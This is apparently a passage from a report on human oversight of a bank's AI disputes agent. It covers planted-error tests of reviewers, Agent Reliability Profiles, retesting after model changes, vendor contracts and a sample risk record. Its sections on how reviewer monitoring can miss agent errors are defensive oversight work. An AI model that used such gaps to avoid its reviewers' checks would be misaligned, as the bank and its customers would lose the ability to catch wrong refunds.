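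At 2,000 cases a day, an error rate just below 1% still means almost 20 wrong cases a day. The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every error. If they recognise only 70%, finding no errors shows only that the true rate is below about 1.4%.

A clean sample can also miss a problem that affects few people. If 1% of disputes come from customers who write in Welsh, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The agent could misread half of their messages and still appear reliable. To detect this, the bank would have to take separate samples of those customers and of any other group it has reason to worry about.

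### Running planted-error tests safely

A planted error must never reach a customer or move money. The bank can invent the cases, or alter copies of closed ones after removing the customers' details. The payment software should reject every planted refund, even if the investigator approves it. Before the first test, someone should approve a planted refund to confirm that the software stops it. The bank also has to keep these cases out of its complaint figures, its regulatory returns and any records it uses to improve the agent.

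Someone who knows which cases are planted should be available throughout the test. An investigator who finds three planted duplicates from one merchant may follow the bank's instructions and hold all of that merchant's refunds. The person running the test can then tell her immediately that the cases were planted, before genuine customers' refunds are delayed.

Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or in which cases. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but leave the details open. As one safeguard, the bank could judge individual investigators only on records much longer than a month. If two investigators each see 25 planted errors in a month and stop 20 and 15 of them, the intervals for their detection rates are about 61% to 91% and 41% to 77%, which overlap too much to rank the two fairly. The bank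 could still use monthly results to improve training and the review screen.

The tests measure only the kinds of error that their designers thought to plant. If investigators have a blind spot for a fifth of the agent's errors, as in the earlier example, the designers may share it and leave those errors out. Investigators might then stop 87.5% of the planted errors but only 70% of the real ones. Errors found through random samples, merchants' records and appeals make better test cases than ones the disputes team invents, and so do cases written by someone outside the team.

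Reviewers may also recognise a planted case, perhaps because the customer has no earlier payments. The bank can check this by asking a colleague to pick out the planted cases from a mixed pile. Since people notice errors more readily when errors are common, the bank should plant cases sparingly. Planting 50 in a month would raise the share of wrong refunds that investigators see from 2.4% to about 3.6%. If the bank planted all 50 on one day, planted cases would make up a fifth of that day's queue, and the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

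Whether the results predict behaviour in an unusual real case is still unknown. Hsu and colleagues list it among their open research questions.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Banks currently describe their agents in their own terms, which makes it hard for examiners to compare agents across banks. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and his colleagues propose a standard document for each agent, the Agent Reliability Profile. They published the proposal as a working draft in September 2026, with sponsorship from the non-profit MLCommons.

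A Profile makes one testable claim, that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The disputes agent's Profile might cover only UK card disputes and allow the agent to read records, write case files, email customers and pay refunds. It would list the £200 trigger and the daily cap as controls, and changes to account details as prohibited. The claim would fail if the £200 trigger appeared in the bank's policy but not in the running software, or if the agent decided a mortgage complaint instead of passing it on.

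Every important entry in a Profile shows whether the bank measured the information, took it from the software's settings, copied it from a document or was told it by the agent's owner. The Profile must also show when evidence is missing. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's login can also change records, the Profile must show the conflict.

There are three levels of assurance:

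- **Asserted:** the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests.
- **Validated:** the bank tests the agent in its own systems.
- **Verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

A bank can reach different levels for different parts of the claim, but the overall level is the lowest of them. Suppose an assessor has verified the disputes agent's permissions and controls, and the bank has tested how the agent behaves outside its setting, but nobody has tested whether the investigators' approvals are genuine. The whole Profile is then only "asserted". Without this rule, a bank might commission an expensive test of its software and let readers assume it had tested its people as well. An assessor cannot test in a laboratory whether approvals are genuine, because the evidence has to come from the bank's own approval logs.

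Failing to meet certain minimum conditions, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, also blocks a Profile outright. An agent that completed 99% of its tasks but attempted a prohibited payment could still fail.

Hsu and colleagues report no results yet to show that their proposal works. Their first planned trial will check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They plausibly expect later tests to surprise banks by revealing controls that exist on paper but not in the software, or permissions broader than the policy allows. They leave fairness and compliance with consumer law to other frameworks, so a Profile would not show whether the disputes agent wrongly refuses vulnerable customers.

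A Profile records the controls a bank has chosen and whether they are real, but the bank and its regulators decide how much oversight is enough. A Profile could supply much of the evidence for a defensible case, but the bank would still have to explain why it set the threshold at £200.

### What independent assurers find

EthicAI says its perspective comes from the gap between what organisations attest to and what their evidence supports. It has a commercial interest in that gap and gives no figures for how often it finds one or how large it is. Still, its recommendations are specific enough for a bank's internal auditors to use without hiring anyone.

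The paper argues that the Financial Stability Board's draft set the right standard for human oversight but gave no way to test whether a firm meets it. It proposes five conditions that a firm could show it meets. The firm should define each reviewer's purpose before giving her authority, and keep her independent of commercial targets. In critical work, she should form her own view before seeing the AI's. Someone independent should challenge the system's risk rating before launch, because teams have an incentive to set it too low. The firm should judge oversight by what happened to customers as well as by process figures.

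The first condition is easy to neglect, but if the bank has never decided whether an investigator is there to detect fraud, to protect customers from wrong refusals or to provide a signature, an auditor cannot tell whether the investigator is succeeding. The last condition guards against the possibility that investigators complete every review on time and record their reasons neatly, while the proportion of customers who win on appeal stays the same.

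Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, may not be enough to show that oversight works. Accredited assessors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but EthicAI explains that this covers the management system and does not test whether the oversight of a particular AI use works. A bank could be certified while its investigators approved refunds from a screen that showed no evidence.

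Approval can also become outdated as staff find new uses for an agent. EthicAI recommends comparing the scope a firm approved with the agent's actual use over time. Suppose the bank approved the disputes agent for card payments, and a year later 15% of its cases concern bank transfers, which follow different refund rules. The agent is now used beyond its approved scope, even though nobody changed its software.

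Moorhouse (2026), a consultancy that also responded to the consultation, finds that the most serious gaps often arise from unclear accountability, uneven knowledge of AI and a lack of confidence in risk teams, and less often from missing policies. An auditor could test for this by asking the risk manager who signed the disputes agent's rating to explain one of the agent's decisions from the log. If she cannot, her signature is weak evidence that she challenged the rating.

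The law may also require evidence about individual decisions. According to EthicAI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office proposed in draft guidance of 31 March 2026 that human involvement is meaningful only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks would not count, and firms would have to document the reviewer's part in each decision. The bank's plan to have an investigator approve every refusal fits this approach, provided she records what she examined. If the bank reviewed only a sample of refusals, it would have to treat them all as solely automated and give customers the safeguards for such decisions.

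### When to rate the agent again

A defensible case describes an agent as it was on a certain date. Hsu and colleagues would attach to each Profile a list of which changes cancel it, which require some retesting and which have no effect. For the disputes agent, the list might include the following.

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor releases a new version | Test whole cases again before using it |
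| Prompt | Staff reword an instruction so that the agent closes cases sooner | Rerun the test cases, and rate the agent again if decisions change |
| Tools or access | The agent gains access to bank transfers | Rate it again before the change goes live |
| Volume | Cases rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a day | Recheck materiality, caps and reviewers' workload |
| Incident | The agent pays duplicate refunds | Find the wrong assumption in the rating and correct it |
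| Controls | Staff remove the new-payee trigger | Suspend approval until someone has assessed the effect |
| Time | Nothing else has changed for three months | Repeat the error tests and the stop drill |

The Financial Stability Board warns in its draft that small changes in a prompt's wording can significantly alter a language model's output. For example, if an agent's instruction to "resolve disputes promptly" became "resolve disputes on first contact", the agent might stop asking customers for missing evidence.

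Growth in case volume is easy to miss because the software stays the same. At 3,000 cases a day, about 300 refunds would need approval. Reviewing them would take 25 hours, but the two investigators have only 16 hours between them. Their 70% catch rate was measured under a lighter workload, so the bank could no longer rely on it.

Regular expiry protects against changes that nobody noticed. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a Profile expires after one month or at the first material change, whichever comes sooner. Repeating every test monthly might be excessive for the meeting-notes agent, but seems reasonable for an agent that pays out £316,000 a day.

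Wei You Pan, the MongoDB executive, writes in The Business Times that he asked a senior figure at a global bank whether a bank could adjust an agent's mandate instantly when circumstances shift. That person found the question difficult and wanted to analyse it further. One possible answer is to let software lower the disputes agent's limits immediately when errors rise, but let only a person raise them again, after seeing new evidence.

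### Changes by a vendor

The bank cannot retest a model if it does not know the model has changed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, contracts for critical or important functions must oblige suppliers to report developments that could materially affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. A supplier might argue that a new model version has no such effect, because the service stays available and answers just as quickly. The contract should therefore explicitly require the supplier to report model changes.

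The bank could ask the vendor for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its built-in instructions or its safety filters, along with the vendor's test results and any known weaknesses. The old version should remain available until the bank has finished its tests. Urgent security fixes may have to come sooner, in which case the bank could require approval for more refunds until it has tested the new version. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a reason to give the agent less autonomy or choose another vendor.

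During the notice period, the bank can run both versions on the same 2,000 closed cases. Suppose they disagree on 60, and experienced investigators find that the new version is right in 35 and the old one in 25. Chance could easily produce this split, so it is not good evidence that the new version is better. The 25 new mistakes also deserve attention, because investigators have learned to look for the old ones.

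The bank could detect changes that the vendor did not announce by running the same 200 test cases every night, which would cost £14 at 7p a case. If the agent's decision normally differs from the recorded one in about six cases, and one night it differs in 20, something has probably changed. Hsu and colleagues say that when a new version of a payments agent matches an entry on the list of changes, the bank should suspend the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the responsible committee should be able to see this in the inventory the same day.

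### What justifies more autonomy

Suppose the disputes team wants to raise the approval threshold from £200 to £500 because investigators almost never reject refunds in that range. A low override rate cannot justify the change by itself, for the reasons above. The team needs to know how often the agent is wrong in that range, and what the bank would lose without the review.

If these refunds average £300, a five-minute review that costs £2.08 and catches 70% of errors pays for itself when the error rate exceeds 2.08 ÷ (0.70 × 300), or about 1%. The bank could therefore drop the review if it had good evidence that the rate was lower. Three hundred randomly chosen cases with no errors would be just enough evidence. If the investigators found one error, they would need about 470 cases to support the same conclusion, and if they found two, about 630.

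The bank has to fix the sample size before it starts, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will sometimes succeed by luck. Experienced investigators from outside the disputes team should review the cases, which should come from several months to include busy periods. The bank should also look at what kind of errors remain. If most of the loss came from fraudsters who had learned to claim just under £200, they would respond to a higher threshold by claiming £499.

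An increase in automation is weak evidence that an agent should be allowed to automate more. Moorhouse reports that it helped AXA Partners redesign its claims process with agentic AI, and that the share of claims handled from start to finish without manual work rose from about 4% to more than 12% within nine months, with a plan to reach 30%. Judging whether the remaining oversight was sufficient would also require knowing how many of the automated claims were handled incorrectly.

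If the evidence supports the change, the bank could first raise the review threshold for a random half of refunds between £200 and £500 and keep reviewing the other half. After two months, it could have the same investigators rework samples from both halves and compare the losses. It should decide in advance what result would lead it to restore the old threshold, and keep enough trained investigators to resume those reviews.

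### A sample record for the disputes agent

The record below summarises the bank's case on one page; in practice, it would link to the full evidence. Its estimate of remaining losses starts from an expected loss of £7,584 a day without review. Investigators see refunds that account for £4,992 of this, and at a catch rate of 56% to 81% they would prevent about £2,800 to £4,000 in losses a day. All names, dates and figures are invented.

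| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and scope | Disputes agent, version 3.2. Investigates UK card disputes and pays refunds. Cannot change account details |
| Inherent ratings | Autonomy 4, complexity 3, materiality 3. Operations proposed 2 for materiality; the risk team disagreed because a fault could reach 1,800 customers a day |
| Residual ratings | Autonomy 3, because refunds of £200 or more need approval. Complexity 3, materiality 3 |
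| Main controls | Approval of all refusals and of refunds of £200 or more; new-payee trigger; £130,000 daily cap on small refunds; random sample of 90 small refunds a day |
| Rejected alternatives | Review of every refund: costs £3,750 a day more and prevents £1,814. No review: loses a further £3,494 a day |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 35 of 50 planted errors in November 2026, or 70% (95% interval 56% to 81%) |
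| Errors in small refunds | 30 found in 1,800 sampled. Estimated true rate 2.4% |
| Time to stop | Five drills, 6 to 41 minutes. Fails the 15-minute target |
| Open problem | Deputies did not know that they could order a shutdown. Training due by 18 December 2026; until then, the daily cap is £115,000 |
| Remaining risk | Losses of about £3,500 to £4,800 a day. About 14 customers a month wrongly refused, if refusals have the same error and catch rates |
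| Accepted by | A. Patel, head of operations, 4 December 2026. Challenged by R. Hughes, risk team |
| Expires | 4 March 2027, or on any change to the model, prompt, tools or controls, a serious incident, or volume above 2,400 cases a day |
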